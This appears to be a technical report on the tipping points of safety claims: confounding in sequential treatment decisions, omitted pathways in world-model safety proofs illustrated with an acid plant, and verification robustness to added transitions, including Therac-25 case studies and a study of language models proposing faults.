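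To test this, they used a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions per patient and compared giving antibiotics immediately with withholding them at first. They strongly confounded the first decision, equivalent to Γ = 5. Their method could still conclude that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A naive bound no longer supported that conclusion at Γ = 1.75, because it multiplies every bad outcome by Γ and divides every good one by Γ. Their method also requires the corrections to average 1, so it cannot make every patient's outcome look worse at once.

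Their other simulation concerns children with autism who speak very little. One policy starts with language therapy and adds a speech-generating device after 12 weeks for children who progress slowly. The other uses the device from the start. The 12-week decision may be confounded because devices are scarce and clinicians may reserve them for children who seem likely to benefit.

In one version of the simulation, starting with therapy was worse, but standard evaluation made it look better. The new bounds showed that confounding of Γ = 2 could explain this apparent advantage. In another version, starting with therapy was better, and the method could confirm this up to Γ = 4.2. When the data had no confounding, the tipping points were 2.78 for the new method and 1.32 for the naive bound.

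All these results depend on knowing where the bias enters. Namkoong and colleagues note that their mathematics does not extend directly even to a few confounded decisions. A more flexible assumption gives each period its own limit, as *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) does for two periods. The limits then multiply, so if a written protocol fixes 18 of 20 decisions and the other two each have Λ = 1.2, the product is 1.44, compared with about 38 if all 20 had Λ = 1.2. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) takes a similar approach with the E-value to show which periods of follow-up are most vulnerable to a hidden confounder.

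Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow hidden bias at every decision but assume the hidden variable is memoryless: its value may depend on the patient's current recorded state, but not on its own earlier values or on earlier actions. The problem can then be treated as uncertainty about transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to another), and an algorithm can work backwards from the last decision, taking the worst case at each step.

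Suppose a controller has the same small chance of an accident at each of 20 steps, and the worst-case correction is 1.1. A memoryless hidden variable can raise the chance at each step by 10%, so it can raise the total risk by about 10%. The total risk can rise by the full factor of 6.7 (1.1^20) only if an accident requires an unlikely event at every one of the 20 steps.

How far the error can grow also depends on the system. Bruns-Smith and Zhou analyse a model in which each state is a multiple of the previous one plus random noise. If the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of steps. It grows with the square of the number of steps if disturbances stay the same size, and exponentially if they grow. For example, when disturbances grow by 20% per step, going from 20 to 40 steps multiplies the error by about 40. In all three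 cases the bound increases only with the logarithm of Λ, so in this model the length of the sequence is a bigger problem than the strength of the confounding at each step.

Conclusions from real data can be fragile even under the memoryless assumption. Bruns-Smith and Zhou applied their method to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, using sequences of up to 11 decisions about fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They scored leaving the hospital as +1 and death as −1. A standard method produced a policy whose estimated score was strongly positive for most patients. But at Λ = 2, the policy's average score could be slightly below zero, and for about 1,600 starting states the worst case was as bad as certain death.

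A policy designed for the worst case reduced that number to about 1,000 and kept the average above zero. But at Λ = 3, even this policy's worst case was mostly negative. These figures may be somewhat too pessimistic, because the bounds can be wider than necessary when there are more than two actions, and there were 25 here. Even so, it is easy to imagine a hidden variable in intensive care that doubles or halves the odds of treatment. When a range is this wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the evaluation until researchers have collected data that resolve the confounding.

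Analysts can test one consequence of the memoryless assumption, that the next recorded state should depend only on the current state and action. The assumption would be wrong if an undiagnosed heart condition affected every decision during a hospital stay, as it is for the hidden coin in Namkoong and colleagues' example.

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) study processes that continue indefinitely and settle into a stable long-run pattern. They allow for a hidden trait that stays fixed for each person, such as socio-economic status, and for hidden factors that arise anew at each step. They exclude hidden factors that earlier actions influence, because including them could force an analyst to be "exponentially conservative". This is a serious limitation in medicine, where treatment often changes aspects of a patient's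 health that nobody measures.

If a hidden factor lasts, it may leave traces in the records. In the coin example, a decision-maker who acts unusually often is probably in an episode that will end well. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) uses such patterns to sort whole sequences into groups that probably share a hidden factor. In a sepsis simulator, this approach did much better than methods that ignore confounding.

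Venkatesh and Malikopoulos instead rely on proxies, measured variables that carry information about the hidden one. If the proxies are good enough, an analyst can work out a policy's expected reward without choosing a Λ. Bruns-Smith and Zhou object that nobody can verify from the data whether the proxies are good enough. The method therefore replaces an assumption about the hidden variable's strength with one about how completely the proxies reflect it.

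The simplest remedy is to use records of decisions that did not depend on the hidden variable, but only those who control how decisions are made and recorded can ensure this. Every correction then equals 1, and the estimate is unbiased over any number of steps. Random assignment meets this condition, and so does an automated controller if its log contains every input it used. However, Namkoong and colleagues observe that even automated systems at technology companies often depend on inputs that nobody records.

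A complete log from the acid plant's controller would therefore justify setting Λ to 1. But if every plant in the log had new pipes, the estimate would be correct for those plants and could be badly wrong for a plant with old ones. Raising Λ would not help, because Λ limits how strongly a hidden variable influenced past decisions, and the state of the pipes did not influence them. The strength of an omitted pathway has to be measured by how much harm it adds.

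## What the tipping point of a safety proof would be

An omitted pathway defeats a safety proof when the harm it adds uses up the safety margin. The tipping point is the pathway strength at which this happens, so finding it requires a measure of strength. Three possible measures give very different numbers for the same proof, and one of them fails when the proof is strongest.

Suppose the acid plant's engineers improve their proof, and the proven risk p falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million per year (10⁻⁶). The tolerated risk τ (tau) is still 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), so the margin is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵. A "deployment" is one plant running for one year. The results below are derived here using only elementary probability.

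### The nearest published work

Nobody seems to have published a tipping point for pathways missing from a world model. The closest attempt is *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022). An analyst chooses the worst average performance they would tolerate from a system, and the method finds the smallest change in the system's environment that would push performance past that limit. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn draw a parallel with Cornfield's work on smoking, and argue that engineers find it easier to say how much loss they can tolerate than how far the world might shift.

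In one of the paper's examples, two models were trained on 2015 data to predict who uses healthcare. They were almost equally accurate that year, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. In the paper's tests, the designs that scored as most stable kept performing well under a range of changed conditions.

The method measures the size of a change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is built from the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an event is under one probability distribution than under another. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio under the new conditions. For the acid plant, the smallest change that raises the risk from p to τ has a KL divergence of

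τ × ln(τ/p) + (1 − τ) × ln((1 − τ)/(1 − p)) ≈ 0.00036

It is hard to say whether 0.00036 is large or small, because it is an average over all deployments, and 99.99% of them end without a spill. It is easier to understand the change behind the number, which makes every spill 100 times as likely and leaves everything else almost unchanged.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure a similar tipping point for statistical estimates. They look for the smallest change in a distribution that reverses the sign of an estimate, and report it on a scale from 0 to 1, where values near 1 mean a tiny change is enough.

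Research on the safety of learned world models has mostly addressed other questions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, traces how a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. *When World Models Lie* (2026) estimates a model's prediction errors while the system is running and uses them to correct its safety judgements. This can help with errors that show up in observations before anyone is hurt, but a regulator cannot use it to determine in advance how large an omission would have to be to invalidate the safety claim.

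### A ratio between world and model

The simplest measure applies the density ratio directly. Assume that the real world makes no event more than Λ times as likely as the world model does:

(probability of event in the world) ≤ Λ × (probability of event in the model)

A violation of the specification is one such event, so the true risk is at most Λp. The claim can fail once Λp exceeds τ, which gives a tipping point of

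Λ = τ/p = 100

No better bound is possible without further assumptions. If every kind of spill were 100 times as likely as in the model, and everything else 0.9999 times as likely, the assumption would hold at Λ = 100 and the risk would be exactly τ.

The causal counterpart is the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how far a hidden variable can shift the odds of treatment. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) rewrites a version of that model as a requirement that a density ratio lie between 1/Λ and Λ. A safety claim needs only the upper limit, because the claim still holds if spills are rarer than predicted.

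Like Rosenbaum's Γ, this Λ can be split into two links. Suppose the world model includes a sensor fault but underestimates how common it is. The inequality Ding and VanderWeele proved for confounders applies if we treat the model and the world as two groups of plants. If the fault is a times as common in the world as in the model and multiplies the risk of a spill by b, it can raise the overall risk by a factor of at most ab ÷ (a + b − 1). If a and b are equal, both must be about 199.5 for that factor to reach 100.

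Even then, the fault would have to be common to overturn the claim. If the modeled rate is 1 plant in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 50, a fault that multiplies a plant's risk by 200 raises the average risk to only about five times the modeled figure, and the claim still holds easily.

A tipping point of 100 therefore looks reassuring only if the model contains every harmful event and its errors are limited to how likely each one is. For example, the engineers may have misjudged a fault rate or a pattern of demand that they included. The tipping point also applies to a whole year of operation. If the model could be wrong by the same factor at each of 1,000 steps, the factors could multiply, and a factor of 1.0046 per step would be enough to reach 100.

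### A pathway active in some deployments

The second measure describes the omitted pathway itself. Suppose it is active in a share ε (epsilon) of deployments, and that where it is active the chance of a violation is h. Everywhere else the proof is right and the chance is p. The true risk is then

(1 − ε)p + εh = p + ε(h − p)

so the pathway adds ε(h − p). The claim fails when this exceeds the margin, τ − p. The tipping point is therefore a curve of pairs:

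ε = (τ − p) ÷ (h − p)

| Chance of a violation where the pathway is active (h) | Share of deployments at which the claim reaches its limit (ε) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0099% (1 in 10,101) |
| 10% | 0.099% (1 in 1,010) |
| 1% | 0.99% (1 in 101) |
| 0.1% | 9.9% (1 in 10) |
| 0.01% | 100% |

The first row is the worst case, in which an active pathway always causes a violation. An analyst who knows nothing about h has to use this row, and so must be confident that the pathway is active in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 deployments. The last row is a floor, because a pathway that leaves the risk below τ even where it is active cannot make the claim false, however common it is.

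To get a single number, as the E-value does, one can set both strengths equal to s:

s² − ps − (τ − p) = 0

s = ½(p + √(p² + 4(τ − p))) ≈ 0.995%

So the equal-strength point is about 1% and 1%. If water hammer cracks a joint at 1 plant in 100 each year, and 1 crack in 100 puts acid on the floor where people work, the claim is at its limit. Neither figure sounds extreme for industrial pipework. The proof could tolerate a hundredfold error in its own probabilities, but it can still fail because it leaves out a fairly ordinary pathway.

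The equal-strength point is close to the square root of the margin, so it changes proportionally less than the margin does. If regulators cut the tolerated risk tenfold, to 10⁻⁵, the worst-case share falls to 9 × 10⁻⁶, but the equal-strength point falls only to 0.3%.

Economists call a curve of this kind a breakdown frontier. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, define it as the boundary between the assumptions that lead to a given conclusion and those that do not. They apply it to the effect of child soldiering on wages in northern Uganda, relaxing two assumptions at once: first, that who became a soldier was as good as random, and second, that people would keep the same rank in the wage distribution with or without soldiering. Sufficiently weak conclusions were robust to failures of both assumptions, while some stronger ones were fairly robust to failures of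 the second but not necessarily of the first.

Any pathway beyond the curve for a safety proof makes the safety claim false, because ε, h and p together determine the true risk exactly. By contrast, the evidence is only inconclusive beyond Masten and Poirier's frontier, and a confounder as strong as the E-value could explain an association away but often would not.

#### Counterparts in causal inference

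In causal inference, an exclusion restriction is the assumption that a particular pathway is absent. Suppose researchers randomly encourage some people to take a treatment, then use the encouragement to estimate the treatment's effect. They must assume that encouragement affects the outcome only by changing who takes the treatment, which rules out a direct arrow from encouragement to the outcome. The acid plant's proof likewise assumes that pump commands can put acid on the floor only by making the tank overflow.

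*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) lets such an assumption fail for up to a stated share of the population and works out the full range of effects the data then allow. The tipping point, which Duarte also calls a robustness value, is the smallest share at which the direction of the effect becomes uncertain. The method also covers hidden confounding and can relax several assumptions at once. If nothing limits what happens within the failing share, the equivalent for the acid plant is the worst case of 9.9 × 10⁻⁵.

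*Sensitivity Analysis via the Proportion of Unmeasured Confounding* (Bonvini and Kennedy, 2019) includes a second number for severity, like h. They assume that hidden confounding affects only a share ε of people. In their example, parents' smoking distorts the link between teenage drinking and liver disease, but only for teenagers whose parents smoke at home. Without a limit on severity, confounding in that share can be as bad as the range of the outcome permits. An analyst who knows something about the mechanism can assume less severe confounding, and the conclusion can then withstand a larger affected share.

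*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) uses a still simpler version. It assumes that a robot's real chance of failure exceeds its simulated chance by at most α, and widens its bounds by that amount. The tipping point for α is the margin, 9.9 × 10⁻⁵. This method doesn't require describing a pathway, but it also gives an engineer nothing to compare with a cracked pipe.

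#### Doubts about the argument itself

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the same algebra to assess how far to trust a risk estimate. Its example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, a figure that holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

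Ord and colleagues argue that when the reported risk is tiny, almost any other value is higher. A flaw in the proof could still mean that the true risk is lower, with h below p, but when p is 10⁻⁶, h can be lower by at most 10⁻⁶.

For the acid plant, the same two doubts would add only about 10⁻⁶ to the risk. That would double the proven risk but use up only about 1% of the margin, so whether a flaw matters depends on the tolerated risk as well as on how far the flaw moves the estimate.

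Safety engineers came to consider the worst case, h = 1, because of a practical problem. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the protection software for Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, would fail on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. After a review of the wider plant, the regulators accepted a figure of 1 in 1,000. Part of the reasoning was that anyone reasonably confident in the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as certain.

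Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out when this is justified. If an expert has doubt x that the failure probability is below y, the most pessimistic belief consistent with this is that the system fails with probability y if the expert is right and always fails if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure is then

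x + y − xy

This is the second measure with x as ε, y as p and h equal to 1. To claim a figure of 1 in 1,000 based on a belief in 1 in 10,000, the expert needs to be 99.91% confident in that belief. The acid plant's engineers would need to be 99.99% confident that their proof leaves nothing out.

Bishop and colleagues call this too conservative to be useful by itself, but find that the claim improves quickly with a record of successful operation. An expert who is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005 can at first claim only a probability of 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, the figure falls to 0.00057. A system that always fails would have failed on the first demand, so the record rules out the worst case. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), a later paper in the same line of work, defends very pessimistic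 results because they show which unfavourable possibilities the evidence has not excluded.

In these two works ε is a degree of belief that the argument is wrong, while for the water hammer it was a share of plants. The average risk is the same either way, but the harm is distributed differently. Suppose there are 10,000 plants, and ε and h are both 1%. If 100 of the plants have the weak joint, about one spills acid each year. If there is a 1% chance that every plant has it, there will most likely be no spills, but there is a 1% chance of about 100 a year. A regulator may not consider these two situations equal, even though a limit on average risk makes no distinction between them.

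The second measure assumes that the proof is correct wherever the pathway is inactive. It also treats ε as a fixed number, although the system's own choices may affect it. It does not show what value of ε is realistic. When a world model omits several pathways, their added risks all count against the same margin.

### A chance of error at every step

The third measure comes from the footnote in which Dalrymple and colleagues sketch how model error would weaken a guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that a system will meet its specification over n steps, and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

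(1 − ε)ⁿ

A tipping point requires the reverse calculation, from the tolerated risk back to ε. With a proven risk of zero, the claim holds as long as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ is no more than τ, so

ε ≤ 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/n) ≈ τ/n

For 1,000 steps and τ = 10⁻⁴, ε must stay below about 10⁻⁷. If the proven risk is 10⁻⁶ instead of zero, the limit is about 9.9 × 10⁻⁸.

This limit allows only one error in ten million steps, so no one could verify it by testing the model one step at a time. The limit also depends on the length of a step. If the acid plant's controller acts once a minute, a year has 525,600 steps and ε must stay below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both limits describe the same year and the same tolerated risk, so a per-step ε has no meaning without a stated step length.

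The formula counts every model error as a violation, so it is in effect the second measure's worst case spread over many steps. If only 1 error in 100 leads to a violation, the limit for 1,000 steps rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵.

The formula also treats the risk of error as new at every step, which is reasonable for a random sensor glitch but not for a permanent omission. Suppose 1 plant in 10,000 has a weak joint that the model lacks, and the model is correct for all the others. At any step, the model is wrong with probability 10⁻⁴. The formula guarantees only a 90.5% probability of success over 1,000 steps, although at least 99.99% of plants are safe. The guarantee is valid but far too pessimistic, and the real tipping point for this kind of omission is 1,000 times higher than the one the formula gives.

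Bishop and colleagues warn against the same shortcut. Someone who has a cautious failure probability for a single demand should not raise the corresponding chance of success to the power of m to cover m demands. They have to redo the calculation for the longer period, because the most pessimistic belief about one demand may not be the most pessimistic belief about many.

The third measure therefore requires a known number of steps and a limit on error that holds at every step. For a missing pipe, the number of plants with the weakness is more informative than the model's error rate per minute.

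### When the proven risk is zero

Some proofs show that a violation is impossible in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and level 9 includes formal proofs that the probability of failure is exactly zero relative to the model. The first two measures give different results on whether such a proof is the most robust kind.

| Proven risk (p) | Tipping point for the density ratio (Λ) | Worst-case share (ε at h = 1) | Equal-strength point |
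|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.949% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.995% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 | about 10⁻⁴ | 1.000% |
| 0 | none | 10⁻⁴ | 1% |

At p = 0 the density ratio has no tipping point, because any finite Λ multiplied by zero is zero. A world model could be wrong by a factor of a billion about everything it contains without affecting the claim. But a cracked pipe that spills acid in 1 deployment in 1,000 would exceed the rate the claim allows by a factor of ten. The model assigns that spill zero probability, so its density ratio is infinite and no finite Λ covers it.

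The analogy with confounding fails mainly because an omitted pathway creates events to which the model gives zero probability. A confounder distorts the probabilities of events already in the data, so a ratio is a natural way to describe its strength. The strength of an omitted pathway can only be measured additively, as the actual probability of the events it creates. As Ord and colleagues note, there may still be a real risk of a catastrophe that a report calls impossible, because the report's argument may be flawed.

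The problem exists even when p is above zero, but it is easier to miss. At p = 10⁻⁶, the model gives some probability to acid on the floor because the tank might overflow. A cracked pipe can then look like a hundredfold error in a known risk. But the model gives zero probability to the more specific event of acid on the floor without an overflow, so the ratio for that event is infinite. Whether Λ seems to cover an omitted pathway therefore depends on how coarsely one describes the harm.

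Cutting the proven risk in the table from 10⁻⁵ to zero could take enormous effort. It makes the claim infinitely more robust by the density ratio, but raises the worst-case share by only a ninth. Once the proven risk is low enough, better proofs about the same model add almost no protection against what the model leaves out.

#### Ratios with an additive allowance

A combined measure avoids having to choose. Let the world's probability for any event be at most Λ times the model's, plus an allowance δ (delta) for whatever the model lacks. The claim then holds as long as

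Λp + δ ≤ τ

With p = 10⁻⁶, δ can be as large as 9 × 10⁻⁵ if the model's own probabilities are off by a factor of ten, and 5 × 10⁻⁵ if they are off by a factor of fifty. With p = 0, δ can be as large as τ for any Λ.

Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, went through the same change. Its pure form limits only the ratio by which any published result can become more likely when one person's data change. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that the approximate form adds a term, δ, which should be very small, while a relatively large ratio can still give meaningful protection. The acid plant is similar. A tenfold ratio uses only about 9% of its margin, but a δ of 1 in 1,000 would be ruinous.

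The combined measure is called the hockey-stick divergence. *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) defines it as the most by which any event's probability under one distribution can exceed a fixed multiple of its probability under the other. For the acid plant, the multiple is Λ and the divergence must be no more than δ. Cryptographers also separate the two kinds of difference. *Mosaics of combinatorial designs for information-theoretic security* (2021) notes that the KL divergence is infinite when an event is possible under one distribution but impossible under the other, and includes a separate term for the probability of such events in its bound on the total difference between distributions.

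Namkoong, Ma and Glynn acknowledge that their stability measure has the same limitation. It covers only changes under which outcomes that were impossible in the original distribution stay impossible. They argue that this matters little in practice, because it is natural to model quantities such as waiting times with a long tail in which no value is impossible. That is a fair defence for a queue, but it does not help a proof whose purpose is to show that some outcomes cannot happen.

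#### The overlap assumption

Statisticians face a related difficulty when some people have no chance of getting a treatment. Causal estimates from records usually assume overlap, meaning that everyone could have been either treated or untreated. If doctors never give a drug to patients with kidney failure, reweighting the records can't show what it would do to them. Cui and Li (2025), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap*, point out that the analyst must then extrapolate, and that an average effect that includes such patients could take any value if the outcome has no upper or lower limit.

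A world model without breakable pipes has the same problem as records without treated kidney patients. The additive measures still give an answer because a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how much an active pathway can add to the chance of a spill. If the specification limited expected deaths instead, even a tiny ε could violate that limit unless there were also an upper bound on how many people a spill might kill.

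Cui and Li allow for both problems at once. Their model limits hidden confounding to a ratio of Λ for most people, while a share δ may be confounded to any degree and may have had no chance of getting one of the treatments. To keep the answer informative, they estimate an average effect that gives no weight to people for whom overlap fails. This is sensible in a drug study, but a safety proof cannot do the same, because it would exclude exactly the plants with cracked pipes, and the acid that spills there still counts.

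Overlap is also easier to check. Anyone with the hospital's records can look for groups of patients who never received the drug, unless those groups are defined by something the records leave out. An omitted pathway is always like those unrecorded groups, because the model has no category for it.

Using many world models instead of one helps only if at least one of them contains the pathway. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, assume that one of a set of theories of the world is true. The safest course is to rely on whichever theory predicts the most harm. Their method refines this by weighting each theory's predicted harm by how plausible the theory is given the data. In the simplest setting, they prove that, with enough data, the true risk is no higher than the risk predicted by the theory with the highest weighted prediction.

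The proof requires the true theory to start with some weight. Bayes' rule updates a theory's weight by multiplication, so a theory that starts at zero stays there whatever the data. If every member of the committee assumes that pipes cannot break, even the most pessimistic will put the risk from water hammer at zero, however widely they disagree about pumps and sensors.

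## Computing which added events a verified system can survive

Even when the proven risk is zero, events left out of the proof could make its conclusion false. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software and machines, have written programs that compute exactly, for small systems, which events can be added before the conclusion fails.

### Robustness as sets of added transitions

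These programs work on labelled transition systems, which consist of a list of states, including a starting state, a list of actions and a list of transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action and a state that can follow. A model of the acid plant might include the transition "level normal, pump on, level high". If several transitions share the same state and action, any of them may happen. Any transition not on the list is impossible in the model.

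*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) describes the environment and the controller as separate systems. It starts with a controller that provably prevents violations in the expected environment, then adds transitions to that environment. The controller survives a set of added transitions if no violation is possible when the environment can use all of them.

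Removing transitions can never cause a violation, so every subset of a survivable set is also survivable. An analysis therefore only needs to list the maximal survivable sets, where adding any other transition would make a violation possible. Meira-Góes and colleagues define a controller's robustness as the collection of its maximal sets.

Their running example has an environment with three states. It starts in state 1, and an action, a, takes it to state 2. The controller blocks the only other action. The safety property says that a may happen at most twice, and in the original environment it can happen only once. One could add eight more transitions for a, which makes 256 possible sets of additions. Three of these are maximal:

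- 1 → 3 and 2 → 3
- 1 → 3 and 3 → 2
- 3 → 1, 3 → 2 and 3 → 3 (harmless because nothing leads to state 3)

Adding either 2 → 3 or 3 → 2 alone is harmless, but adding both creates a loop in which *a* can happen any number of times. A list of transitions that the system can survive individually would therefore be misleading, much as a list of weak confounders can be misleading when they act together.

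The maximal sets are a yes-or-no version of a breakdown frontier, since a set of additions is safe if it fits inside one of them and unsafe otherwise. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) gave an earlier definition that used whole sequences of actions instead of individual transitions. Individual transitions are easier to list, and engineers can ask whether each one could really happen.

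### Finding the maximal sets

Checking every set of additions with an ordinary verifier is slow because the number of sets doubles with each transition that could be added. Meira-Góes and colleagues use a faster algorithm with four steps.

1. Add every possible transition to the environment, so that any action can lead from any state to any other.
2. Combine this environment with the controller and the safety property. Each state of the combined system records where the environment is, where the controller is and how close the property is to a violation. All violations lead to a single error state.
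3. Solve a game on the combined system. The player may delete added transitions but not original ones, and wins by keeping the system away from the error state forever. The solution is the set of states from which the player can win.
4. Go through every subset of the winning states. For each one, delete just enough added transitions to keep the system inside it. The additions that remain form a survivable set. Finally, discard any set that lies inside another.

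In the running example, a combined state consists of the environment's state and the number of times a has happened. The player loses in state 1 after two a's, because the original transition allows a third a and the player cannot delete that transition. The other six combined states that the system can reach without an error are winning, so the fourth step must examine their 63 non-empty subsets.

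In the fourth step, deleting a transition removes it from the environment in every situation, because the environment does not record how many times *a* has occurred. The transition 2 → 3, for example, may be harmless after one *a* but unsafe after two, and the player cannot delete it only in the second case. Different deletions therefore lead to different maximal sets, and the algorithm has to explore many combinations.

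In the worst case, the running time grows in proportion to

2^(E × C × (P − 1))

where E, C and P are the numbers of states in the environment, the controller and the property. For a model with 5, 21 and 5 states, the exponent is 420, and one more environment state would add another 84. In practice, many subsets give the same deletions, and Meira-Góes and colleagues skip those whose states are not connected to one another. Their program then took less than five seconds on each of their case studies. Without the shortcut, every case except the running example exceeded a five-minute limit.

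The problem is much easier when the property only declares some of the environment's states unsafe. Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues (2021) proved in *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* that there is then only one maximal set, provided the controller never chooses an action that could lead to an unsafe state in the original model. The running time grows only with the square of the number of states, but their prototype still ran out of memory on a model with 5,120 states and 10 actions, which has 262 million possible transitions.

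### The Therac-25 and the Therac-20

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. It could fire X-rays or an electron beam, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In X-ray mode, a part called the flattener had to be in place. The older Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that prevented the beam from firing if the flattener wasn't in place, while the Therac-25 relied largely on software.

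Meira-Góes and colleagues modeled both machines. The environment is a nurse who types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready", and presses "b" to fire. The safety property requires the flattener to be in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam. Both machines pass ordinary verification when the nurse behaves as expected.

The researchers allowed any addition to the nurse's behaviour that still fired the beam at most once. The Therac-20 tolerated everything the Therac-25 did and more, with 26 transitions in its maximal set against 21. For example, both machines tolerate a nurse who keeps pressing enter, but only the Therac-20 tolerates a nurse who selects electrons, presses the "up" key and changes the selection to X-rays. On the Therac-25, the nurse can then fire the beam before the flattener has rotated into place.

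Meira-Góes and colleagues then changed the Therac-25's software in the model so that the terminal ignores all keystrokes after displaying "beam ready" until the turntable is in position. The repaired machine survives exactly the same added events as the Therac-20, without any new hardware.

The historical record supports the comparison. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two fatal overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. An experienced operator typed "x" by mistake, then used the "up" key to go back and change it to "e", the opposite of the nurse's correction in the model. The first patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. The centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault at first, because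 it appeared only when the operator edited quickly. A transition system includes every order in which events can happen, so checking it does not depend on how fast a tester types.

The real Therac-20 contained the same bug. At a training centre in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using the machine. He traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings, which triggered the bug, but the hardware had blocked the beam each time.

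This success is retrospective, however, because the researchers knew about the accidents when they built the model. They included the "up" key in its list of actions even though the expected workflow never uses it. If they had left the key out, no added transition could have involved it.

Two other case studies show how the results can guide a designer. One is a patient-controlled pain medicine pump that must not give medicine after a power failure. It stays safe under several changes in how the nurse operates it, but not if it is unplugged during treatment. The other is the gate system for London's Oyster travel card, which is supposed to prevent passengers from tapping in with one card and out with another. It survived no additions that met the researchers' constraints. Both systems are safe when used as expected, but a very ordinary departure from that use makes them unsafe.

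### Why counting transitions is not enough

The number of transitions in a maximal set does not work as a score, as an example from the 2021 paper shows. One drone tries to observe a building without being caught by a second drone, which patrols clockwise. The model has 2,000 possible transitions, and the expected behaviour uses 60 of them. A controller that keeps the first drone at a distance survives 1,936 of the 2,000, and one that sometimes approaches the building survives 1,928.

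The bolder controller scores only 0.4 percentage points lower, but the eight transitions that make the difference include the patrol drone moving faster than expected, which could easily happen. Most of the other 1,928 would require a drone to jump between distant places or do something equally strange. A controller that never acts gets the top score because it survives all 2,000.

As with any tipping point, someone still has to judge plausibility. Here they do so by going through the transitions and deciding which are physically possible, rather than by comparing the result with a benchmark.

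### Asking language models what could happen

Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, use language models to propose the added transitions. The prompt contains the transition systems, the meanings of the states and actions, the relevant physical laws and an instruction to list all the faults that could really occur. A conventional program then checks every combination of the proposed transitions and finds the maximal sets that the system can survive.

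Shih and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Therac-25, a small manufacturing cell and a protocol for sending messages over unreliable channels. They then judged by hand which proposals in each list were physically feasible. The last row of the table follows from their counts.

| | Manufacturing cell | Therac-25 | Message protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible transitions | 108 | 64 | 2,048 |
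| Proposed by GPT | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| Of these, feasible | 16 (89%) | 6 (67%) | 10 (63%) |
| Proposed by Claude | 26 | 21 | 168 |
| Of these, feasible | 14 (54%) | 8 (38%) | 60 (36%) |
| Feasible and on both lists | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Feasible and on at least one list | 17 | 9 | 65 |

For the Therac-25, GPT proposed 9 of the 64 transitions, and the machine stays safe with 7 of them added together. The transitions that make it unsafe include a nurse selecting electrons by mistake and then choosing again, so this much smaller search still found the known weakness.

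An infeasible proposal mainly wastes computing time. Claude's 26 proposals for the manufacturing cell can form 67 million sets, and the program had not finished checking them after 24 hours. A missed transition is more serious because the program never checks it, so the guarantee does not cover a world in which it can happen. It can also make approved transitions unsafe. In the three-state example, if the proposer lists 2 → 3 but misses 3 → 2, the program would approve 2 → 3, although the two together are fatal.

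The percentages in the table show what share of proposals were feasible. They don't measure how many feasible transitions the models missed, but comparing the lists shows some of the ones they missed. On the Therac-25, GPT missed three feasible transitions that Claude found, and Claude missed one that GPT found. On the message protocol, GPT found only 10 of the 65 known feasible transitions.

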